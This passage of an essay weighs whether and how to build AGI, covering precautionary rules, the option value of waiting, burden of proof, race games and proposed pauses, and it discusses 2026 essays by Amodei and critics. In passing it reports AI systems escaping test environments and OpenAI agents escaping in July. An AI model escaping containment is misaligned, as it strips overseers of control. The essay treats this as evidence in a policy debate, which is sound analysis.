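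Some defenders of precaution prefer minimax regret, a rule that also counts missed benefits. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice would have, and the rule is to pick the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. In Bostrom's model for people now alive, never launching AGI gives them 40 more years, while launching it gives them 1,400 years or none. Maximin forbids the launch, because 40 years is better than none. Minimax regret favours launching, because people can lose at most 40 years by launching but may miss 1,360 by refusing. If future generations count and extinction would lose far more than success could gain, both rules favour not launching. Calling a decision "precautionary" doesn't settle which rule to use or whose lives to count.

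### A precaution that passes its own test

Steel keeps the principle general but makes it adjustable. Each version specifies how bad the harm must be, how much evidence people need, and which precaution they should take. He also requires consistency, which means that a precaution must not be "recommended against by the same version" of the principle that supports it. His efficiency requirement is that people should choose the cheapest precaution that passes the consistency test.

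Many simple arguments against AGI fail the consistency test. Suppose the rule is that governments should ban anything that might cause millions of deaths. AGI might, but so might a ban, because AGI might have saved millions of lives. The rule therefore forbids the ban too.

Limiting the rule to risks of extinction helps but doesn't solve the problem. A permanent ban on AGI might leave humanity defenceless against some later danger, and so might a five-year pause, if an extinction-level pandemic that AGI could have stopped struck in the fourth year. If the mere possibility of extinction is enough to forbid an action, the rule forbids a ban or a pause as well as building AGI.

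Steel solves this by requiring as little evidence as possible while keeping the rule consistent. For instance, governments could prohibit anything that adds at least one percentage point to the risk of extinction. If AGI carries a 20% risk, the rule forbids launching it. If other dangers have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year and AGI would remove them, a five-year pause adds about half a percentage point, so the rule allows the pause. It forbids a permanent ban, because the added risk would reach one percentage point after about ten years.

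This version requires estimates, but they only have to be accurate enough to distinguish 20% from 0.5%. If AGI remained just as dangerous after ten years, however, the rule would forbid both launching it and waiting any longer. People would then have to raise the threshold, perhaps to five percentage points, so that the rule again forbade only the more dangerous option.

Efficiency matters when several precautions would work. Aguirre's plan, for instance, would prevent AGI but allow limited AI. Stopping all AI research might make people equally safe, but it would deprive them of useful medical tools. If both plans kept the risk below the threshold, Steel's principle would favour Aguirre's. If safety tests alone did so with fewer drawbacks, it would favour the tests. But Aguirre's plan would have to be consistent too. If limited AI couldn't protect humanity from other dangers, keeping the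 plan in place forever would eventually fail for the same reason as a permanent ban.

### What is waiting worth?

People can still launch AGI later if they wait, but they can't undo the launch of a deadly one. Economists say that waiting has option value, the value of keeping a choice open until people know more.

Suppose a successful AGI is worth 100, a catastrophe is worth −300, never building AGI is worth 0, and the risk of catastrophe is 20%. If people wait a few years and test the system first, success is worth 95 because its benefits arrive later. If the system fails the test, they don't launch it.

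| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Never build | – | 0 |
| Build now | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 | 20 |
| Wait for a test that catches every unsafe system | 0.8 × 95 | 76 |
| Wait for a test that catches half of them | 0.8 × 95 − 0.1 × 300 | 46 |
| Wait for a test that reveals nothing | 0.8 × 95 − 0.2 × 300 | 16 |

Building now is better than never building, but waiting for a good test is nearly four times as valuable as building now. Even a poor test can justify waiting. If the test catches a fraction c of unsafe systems and never rejects a safe one, waiting is worth 16 + 60c. This is more than the value of building now, which is 20, if the test catches more than one in fifteen unsafe systems.

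False alarms make a test less valuable. If a test that catches half of unsafe systems also rejects 20% of safe ones, waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 95 − 30, or about 31. If it rejects 40% of safe ones, waiting is worth less than 16, so people should build now. These figures assume that developers abandon any system that fails. If they could repair it and try again, waiting would be worth more.

The case for waiting also depends on the catastrophe being irreversible. If people could undo a failed launch with a loss of 10, launching now would be worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 10 = 78, slightly more than waiting for a perfect test. They could then learn by trying, as they do with most inventions.

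Waiting makes people worse off if they learn nothing, or if they learn that a system is unsafe and launch it anyway. So a pause needs researchers working on safety and decision-makers who will act on what they find. A pause that also stopped the safety research would be worth 16.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Alan Randall's version of the precautionary principle says that a precaution should both protect people and produce evidence about the threat. The more evidence a precaution is likely to produce, the less evidence people need before adopting it. This favours restrictions that let researchers study powerful systems in isolation over restrictions that prevent anyone from studying them.

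### Irreversible for whom?

Supporters of AGI can reply that delay is irreversible too. If a two-year wait reduces the value of success from 100 to 95, that loss is spread unevenly. Most people lose very little, but some of the 120 million or so who die during the wait lose everything AGI could have given them. Waiting preserves the option to build AGI later, but these people won't be alive to benefit from it.

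This is a good reason not to call waiting the safe choice. But extinction would also kill everyone those people hoped would outlive them, and leave nobody to correct the mistake. If a two-year delay turned out to be unnecessary, the survivors could still build AGI. So irreversibility is a reason against both delay and risking extinction, but a much stronger one against risking extinction, at least if it matters that humanity continues.

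A restriction can also be hard to reverse. Governments sometimes keep rules long after the reasons for them have gone, and a regulator set up to prevent AGI might never admit that AGI was safe. People who thought they were waiting would then in effect have chosen never to build it. A pause could instead end on a fixed date unless legislators voted to renew it, but they might let it end before anyone had learned enough.

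### Who should have to prove what?

The burden of proof matters when the evidence is unclear. A criminal court acquits a defendant if the prosecution can't prove guilt, while a drug regulator refuses to approve a medicine if its maker can't show that it works and is safe enough. Under the court's rule, developers could go ahead with AGI until critics proved it dangerous, but under the regulator's rule they would have to wait until they could show that it works and is safe enough.

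The futurist Max More defends the first approach. *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) starts from people's freedom to innovate and puts the burden of proof on "those who propose restrictive measures". It also tells decision-makers to count the benefits lost through a restriction and to treat natural dangers as seriously as technological ones. More argues that people would have no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays if earlier generations had followed the precautionary principle. He adds that people learn by acting as well as by planning. But as with cars, people could survive early mistakes with these technologies and learn from them.

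AGI might also qualify for restriction under More's own principle. It allows restrictions when the possible harm is both severe and significantly probable, and gives irreversible harms priority over temporary ones. Extinction is as severe and irreversible as a harm can be, and most people would consider a 5% chance of a plane crash significant. The principle discounts harms people could adapt to, but they couldn't adapt to extinction. However, it puts known threats to health ahead of hypothetical ones, and immediate threats ahead of distant ones, so More could argue that disease and ageing should come first.

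There are good reasons to put much of the burden of proof on developers. They know the most about their systems and can run tests that outsiders can't. If they could go ahead until someone else proved their systems dangerous, they would have a reason not to look for dangers. Critics would have to prove that an unreleased system was deadly without being able to examine it, and conclusive proof might come only from a catastrophe.

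But developers can't prove that AGI is safe, so demanding proof would amount to banning it forever. They need a standard they could in principle meet. In the example above, launching is better than never launching if the chance of success is above 75%, because 0.75 × 100 equals 0.25 × 300. If a catastrophe were worth −9,900, because it would also destroy a long future, the chance of success would have to be above 99%. So people who disagree about the value of future generations will also disagree about how high the standard should be. The standard should also be higher if a short wait could make the launch much safer.

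The two sides could also share the burden of proof. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri suggests that people who want to restrict an activity should provide some evidence of serious harm, and that people who want to carry it out should provide information about its safety. Critics of AGI can already point to AI systems that escaped from test environments. Those escapes are enough reason to ask developers why their next system would stay under control, though they don't prove that AGI would be catastrophic.

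People who want a longer pause should have to justify it too. They could say which question researchers are trying to answer, how another year would help, and what result would persuade them to allow a launch. If no result would persuade them, they want a permanent ban, which they can't justify by the value of learning more.

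## Does it matter that someone else would build it?

Many developers agree that AGI is dangerous but build it anyway, because they expect someone worse to build it if they don't. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, Anthropic's chief executive writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", whereas building it too fast is reckless. He presents Anthropic as a middle way. Many developers rely on some version of this reasoning:

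1. Someone will build AGI whatever we do.
2. It is better for careful people to build it than careless ones.
3. We are careful.
4. So we may build it.

Amodei presents the two harms of abstaining as alternatives, and they can't both occur. If others would build AGI anyway, one company's refusal wouldn't deprive humanity of a cure for cancer, though people might get it later or from a government that rationed it. If the refusal did prevent AGI, it would also prevent the dangers.

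### Will someone build it anyway?

The claim that someone else would build AGI anyway can mean that they would build it eventually or that they would build it just as soon. Someone may well build AGI by 2100 whatever Anthropic does, but that is a poor reason for Anthropic to build it by 2030.

Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. Few of those projects could afford the computing power that the leading companies use, so the count alone doesn't show that AGI is unstoppable. If the leaders stopped together, the others would have to catch up without newer models to copy.

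People have also held back from things they could probably do. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, yet as far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a person. But AGI might give a country an enormous advantage over its rivals, which cloning a person doesn't, so restraint would be much harder.

The prediction that someone will build AGI can also be self-fulfilling. In a bank run, each customer withdraws money because they expect the others to, and the bank fails even if it was sound. Each customer is right that leaving their own money in wouldn't save the bank. Similarly, AGI may be hard to stop partly because the leading companies all expect one another to build it.

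### Replacing a developer or adding one

If a reckless developer would otherwise build AGI, a more careful one makes everyone safer by taking their place. But if the careful developer starts a competing project instead, the reckless one is still building AGI and may now work faster to stay ahead.

An engineer who joins an AI company is more like the first woman, since someone else would probably have taken the job. A new company is more like the second, because it adds a competitor without removing one. Amodei (2026) admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

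Amodei thinks Anthropic makes up for this through a "Race to the Top", in which it shows that safe practices are possible and competitors copy them. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example also encourages others to race to superintelligence. Mowshowitz adds that a company can set a good example from second place. Amodei agrees, but thinks this works less well.

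Whether joining the race helps depends on how much it makes everyone hurry. Suppose a careless company working alone would build an AGI with a 30% risk of catastrophe. A careful company then joins, with an even chance of finishing first. Its AGI would carry a 10% risk, but the competition raises the careless company's risk to 40%. The overall risk falls to 25%. If the careful company also has to hurry, and its own risk rises to 25%, the overall risk is 32.5%, and staying out would have been safer.

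### Everyone is the careful one

In a 1981 study by the psychologist Ola Svenson, 88% of a group of American students thought they were safer drivers than the typical member of the group. AI developers may overestimate their own safety in the same way. People who worried about the dangers of AGI started three companies to build it. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they didn't trust Google with AGI. In 2021 some of its staff left to found Anthropic because they wanted to take safety more seriously, and in 2023 Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, started xAI as another alternative.

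The blogger Scott Alexander wants to leave room for the most safety-minded companies to get as far ahead as they can, pause together, make their AI safe, and release it just before the others catch up. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, the programmer Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects that anyone can adopt the plan "we are the good guys, so we should accelerate". He thinks Alexander's plan is in practice the same as that of people who simply want America to dominate.

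He is right that the plans begin the same way, but they differ when it is time to pause. Nobody can see this difference until late in the race, when the leading company has most to gain by continuing. In a passage quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander replies that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and that a pause among the careful companies is only his second.

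Sincere caution may not be enough either. Rendall and colleagues warn of the "unilateralist's curse", in which several people can each act alone, so the least cautious one decides for all of them. If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of mistaking a deadly system for a safe one, the chance that at least one launches it is 65%.

Outsiders can test a developer's claim to be careful better than the developer can. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. This is useful evidence about how careful Anthropic is, but a developer can be more careful than its rivals and still not be careful enough to build AGI.

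### Does it excuse taking part?

A pickpocket who says that someone else would have taken the wallet has still stolen it. The excuse fails even if it is true, because the victim's complaint is about what the thief did.

Bernard Williams, who defended loyalty to humanity, discussed a harder case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, can get a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He thinks such work is wrong, but if he refuses, someone more zealous will take the job. If only results matter, George should obviously accept. Williams thought this was far from obvious, because people are specially responsible for what they themselves do. He also thought that a person who drops his deepest commitments whenever someone else's plans make that useful has lost his integrity.

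One could reply that George would be protecting his integrity while other people bore the consequences. If his slow work prevented an attack that would have killed a thousand people, those people would hardly care about his integrity. Williams didn't think integrity always outweighs other considerations. In his other famous example, a captain is about to shoot twenty villagers, but offers to free nineteen if a visitor called Jim shoots one. Williams thought Jim should probably do it.

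But Jim knows exactly whom he will save, and the villagers are begging him to accept. Developers can only guess whether taking part makes people safer, and almost nobody has asked them to do it. An engineer at an AI company is more like George, especially if the engineer intends to slow the work down, since George's advantage over his replacement is that he would get less done, though few AI companies hire people to slow their work.

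Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, puts the burden of proof on people who keep building something that might kill everyone. That seems right. "Someone else would do it" can be part of a justification only if the builder can show that taking part reduces the danger. Even then, it doesn't make the risk acceptable to the people who bear it.

### A race between two players

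Suppose two countries must each decide whether to race to AGI, and each cares only about itself. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. If either races, there is a chance, c, of a catastrophe that leaves both with −10 instead. The table shows each country's expected payoff.

| Chance of catastrophe (c) | Both hold back | One races | Both race |
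|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 each | Racer 3.5, other −1 | −0.1 each |
| 20% | 3 each | Racer 2, other −2 | −1.2 each |

At 10%, racing is better for each country whatever the other does. A country that races gets 3.5 rather than 3 if the other holds back, and −0.1 rather than −1 if the other races too. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and end up much worse off than if both had held back.

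At 20%, a country that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too, because holding back together is worth 3 and racing alone is worth only 2. If it expects its rival to race, it should still race. The best response to a rival that holds back changes at c = 2/15, about 13%, where racing alone and holding back together are worth the same (5(1 − c) − 10c = 3).

Above that level, the better choice depends on how likely the rival is to hold back. If that probability is p, holding back is better when p is greater than (1 − c)/(14c − 1). The confidence a country needs in its rival falls as AGI becomes more dangerous, from 77% if c is 15% to 44% if c is 20% and 22% if c is 30%.

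The decision to race, though, depends on how dangerous the competitors think AGI is. If one country puts the risk at 5%, it will race, and a rival that puts it at 20% should then race as well. Convincing a rival that AGI is dangerous may therefore do as much good as convincing it of one's own good intentions.

The example also assumes that a second racer adds no risk. If c is 20% with one racer but more than about 27% with two, a country does better by holding back, even when its rival is certain to race.

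### What racing does to the risk

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think racing would raise the risk a lot, and argue that even the likely winner shouldn't race. They start from a prisoner's dilemma similar to the one above, but lower the payoff when both sides race from 2 to 1 to reflect the extra danger. That change alone doesn't alter either side's best move, because 1 is still better than the 0 a country gets by holding back while its rival races. Their conclusion depends more on the claims that a rival might not race and that one's own behaviour affects whether it does.

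They make three arguments about the danger. First, making AI do what its makers intend would remove only one of the ways AGI could cause a catastrophe. Someone could still misuse an obedient AGI, a country could start a war to stop a rival from getting one, or people could gradually hand over power. Second, preventing these outcomes requires laws, treaties and public debate, which take time however good the AI is. Third, safety tests are useful only if developers can stop when a system fails them. A race makes stopping harder, and if each model becomes obsolete twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to study it.

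Winning the race to AGI may also bring less power than the racers hope. They usually expect AGI to give them a "decisive strategic advantage", enough power to dominate the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that this might require being far ahead, not just first. Staying far ahead would be hard, because rivals could steal the model or sabotage the data centres. People generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, where the top level can withstand the best-equipped states.

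Rendall and colleagues, who include both of these philosophers, describe three dangers of a race between America and China. America could lose. The race could lead to war, since a country that expects a rival's AI to find its nuclear submarines might be quick to fire in a crisis, even if the fear is mistaken. Both countries could also lose control of the AI by cutting corners on safety to stay ahead of each other.

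They doubt that either country would deliberately attack the other's AI programme now. Both have nuclear weapons, and many politicians still think of superintelligence as science fiction. But that could change if one country's AI were visibly improving itself. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips also comes from Taiwan, which the two countries might fight over even without AI.

They also see little sign that China is racing to superintelligence. China hasn't shown the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and most of the talk about a race comes from America, much of it from technology companies that benefit from it. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because a secret programme would try to leave few signs. The American government, for its part, talks about winning but has let some powerful chips go to China.

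### Must democracies get there first?

The case for an American lead is that AGI might let whoever controls it rule permanently, and that a democracy would abuse such power less than a dictatorship. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a lead would also make AGI safer, because America could use part of it to slow down for safety work at the most dangerous stage, then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Decker (2026) argues similarly in *Three Points About AI Safety* that only a company with a lead can afford costly precautions, and that if the leaders paused, the others would catch up and everyone would take more risks. An AI company sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent.

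The worry about dictatorships is serious, but Rendall and colleagues point out that a monopoly on AGI could also help someone become a dictator in America. They add that Aschenbrenner's plan requires China to let itself fall behind without attacking, and then either accept American terms or be overthrown with bearable losses. The plan also requires an American government that would use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign that the current one would.

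The lead may also be too short. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. But *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If both figures are right, America could use its whole lead for safety work and still need more time.

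Restricting chip sales to China could lengthen the lead by slowing China down. In an essay reported by SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei says China is several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity, and that there is no reason to give its AI industry "a giant boost". Restrictions have an advantage over racing because they delay a rival without hurrying anyone, but they might also convince China that it is in a race.

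### How a pause could backfire

People who reject the excuse that someone else would build AGI still need a better plan, and a pause could make things worse. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists more than a dozen ways this could happen, besides delaying the benefits. They include:

- The pause comes too early, achieves nothing, and makes people unwilling to pause later when it would help.
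- Work moves to less careful companies or less cooperative countries.
- Governments exempt national security, so AI research becomes more military and more secret.
- Some countries cheat on an agreement, or accuse each other of cheating.
- Companies spend their time ticking boxes for regulators instead of making AI safer.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI leaps ahead when the pause ends.

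The jump at the end of a pause could be large. If the computing power a company could buy with the same budget doubled every year, it could buy sixteen times as much after a four-year pause. Governments could reduce the jump by also limiting chips, or by lifting the pause in stages.

Some of the dangers come from merely asking for a pause. If people demand one, don't get it, and no disaster follows, others may stop listening to their warnings. A campaign could also draw governments' attention to how powerful AI is and so start the race it meant to prevent. But Bostrom acknowledges that calls for a pause might do good even when they fail, for instance by getting more money for safety research.

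His list is useful for designing a pause, but it is not a strong argument against having one. It leaves out how likely each failure is, and one could list just as many ways that racing to build AGI could go wrong. Some of the failures are also opposites, since he fears both that some developers could evade a pause and that it could last forever.

Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, thinks the fear of a permanent pause is exaggerated. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (KatjaGrace, 2026), she compares it to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if AGI is as valuable as its supporters say, later generations will probably still want it. This is less reassuring to someone who is 80 and may not live to see a pause end.

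### Could governments enforce a ban?

A ban enforced by governments would change each country's incentives. In the example with a 10% risk, a country gains 0.5 by racing against a rival that holds back, and 0.9 by racing against one that races. If a racer could expect to lose 1 through sanctions, both countries should hold back whatever the other does. A penalty of 2 would create that expected loss if inspectors caught half of all violations, and the countries would need to trust only the inspectors, not each other.

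Inspections matter because promises alone have failed before. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly expanded its programme, and the treaty had no inspectors to catch it. Training the most advanced AI is probably harder to hide, because it takes huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. But Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. A ban might therefore give researchers years or decades, but not last forever.

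Governments would also have to want a ban. Some people hope that an AI accident will persuade them. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, reply that a small accident will look like a fault that engineers can fix, while a large one might come too late. They put more hope in workers who lose their jobs to AI. If these job losses came quickly in many countries, unions could press all their governments for a ban at the same time.

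They acknowledge that gradual job losses might not provoke enough anger to win a ban, so people who want one might have to let automation hurt workers quickly, or even speed it up. Workers would have good reason to resent allies who had helped put them out of work, and the unrest might bring an authoritarian government to power instead of leading to a ban. It would be more honest to tell people about the danger and ask for their support, which polls suggest many would already give.

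### Slowing down if others do

By late 2026, some of the companies in the race were asking to slow it down. OpenAI called for shared standards, and later for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed people. Amodei's September essay proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, an agreement among democratic countries to limit the pace of AI, and then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian ones. He said a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when studying AI's dangers was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had escaped in July.

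In his November essay, Amodei still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He recommends a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much better model to improve later ones. Without such a law, Anthropic will wait 14 days, as an experiment. Amodei says this wait may grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the same article, it used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely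 more than a few months apart.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a delay of 14 days per model generation almost laughable. If six more generations separate people from an AI they can't stop, the delays gain them 84 days. He compares Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he ought to stop.

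Even 84 days is probably generous, because it assumes that all progress stops during each wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, modelled the effects for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. His median estimates are:

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
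| 60-to-90-day wait after every new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

He estimates that the six-week training delay puts off dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. These figures are uncertain, but they suggest that Anthropic's sacrifices affect Anthropic much more than they affect the world. Time spent securing its models could still make them safer, even if it hardly delays dangerous abilities.

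Häggström also objects to Anthropic's condition that it won't adopt the longer waits unless its competitors have to as well. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. He is surely right if Anthropic's own model would cause the catastrophe. If a competitor would cause it a month later if Anthropic stopped, stopping would delay it by a month, and Anthropic would lose whatever influence it had over the competitor. But Anthropic would no longer be the company that caused it, which Williams would say matters.

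A company could also stop first and set its conditions afterwards. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that a leading company stop work on making its AI more capable, move those staff to safety and products, and start again if nobody follows. In the game with a 20% risk, moving from a race to mutual restraint raises each side's payoff by 4.2. If a failed pause lowered the company's payoff by 0.5, pausing would be worth trying if the other side had more than about an 11% chance of following. Irving warns that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others were really pausing, which companies aren't used to doing.

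Lifland wants governments to do something similar on a larger scale. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that America is serious, then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. He would resume research only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then go no faster than necessary to stay ahead. He takes the rival as seriously as Amodei does, but he would find out whether China will agree to slow down before deciding to race.
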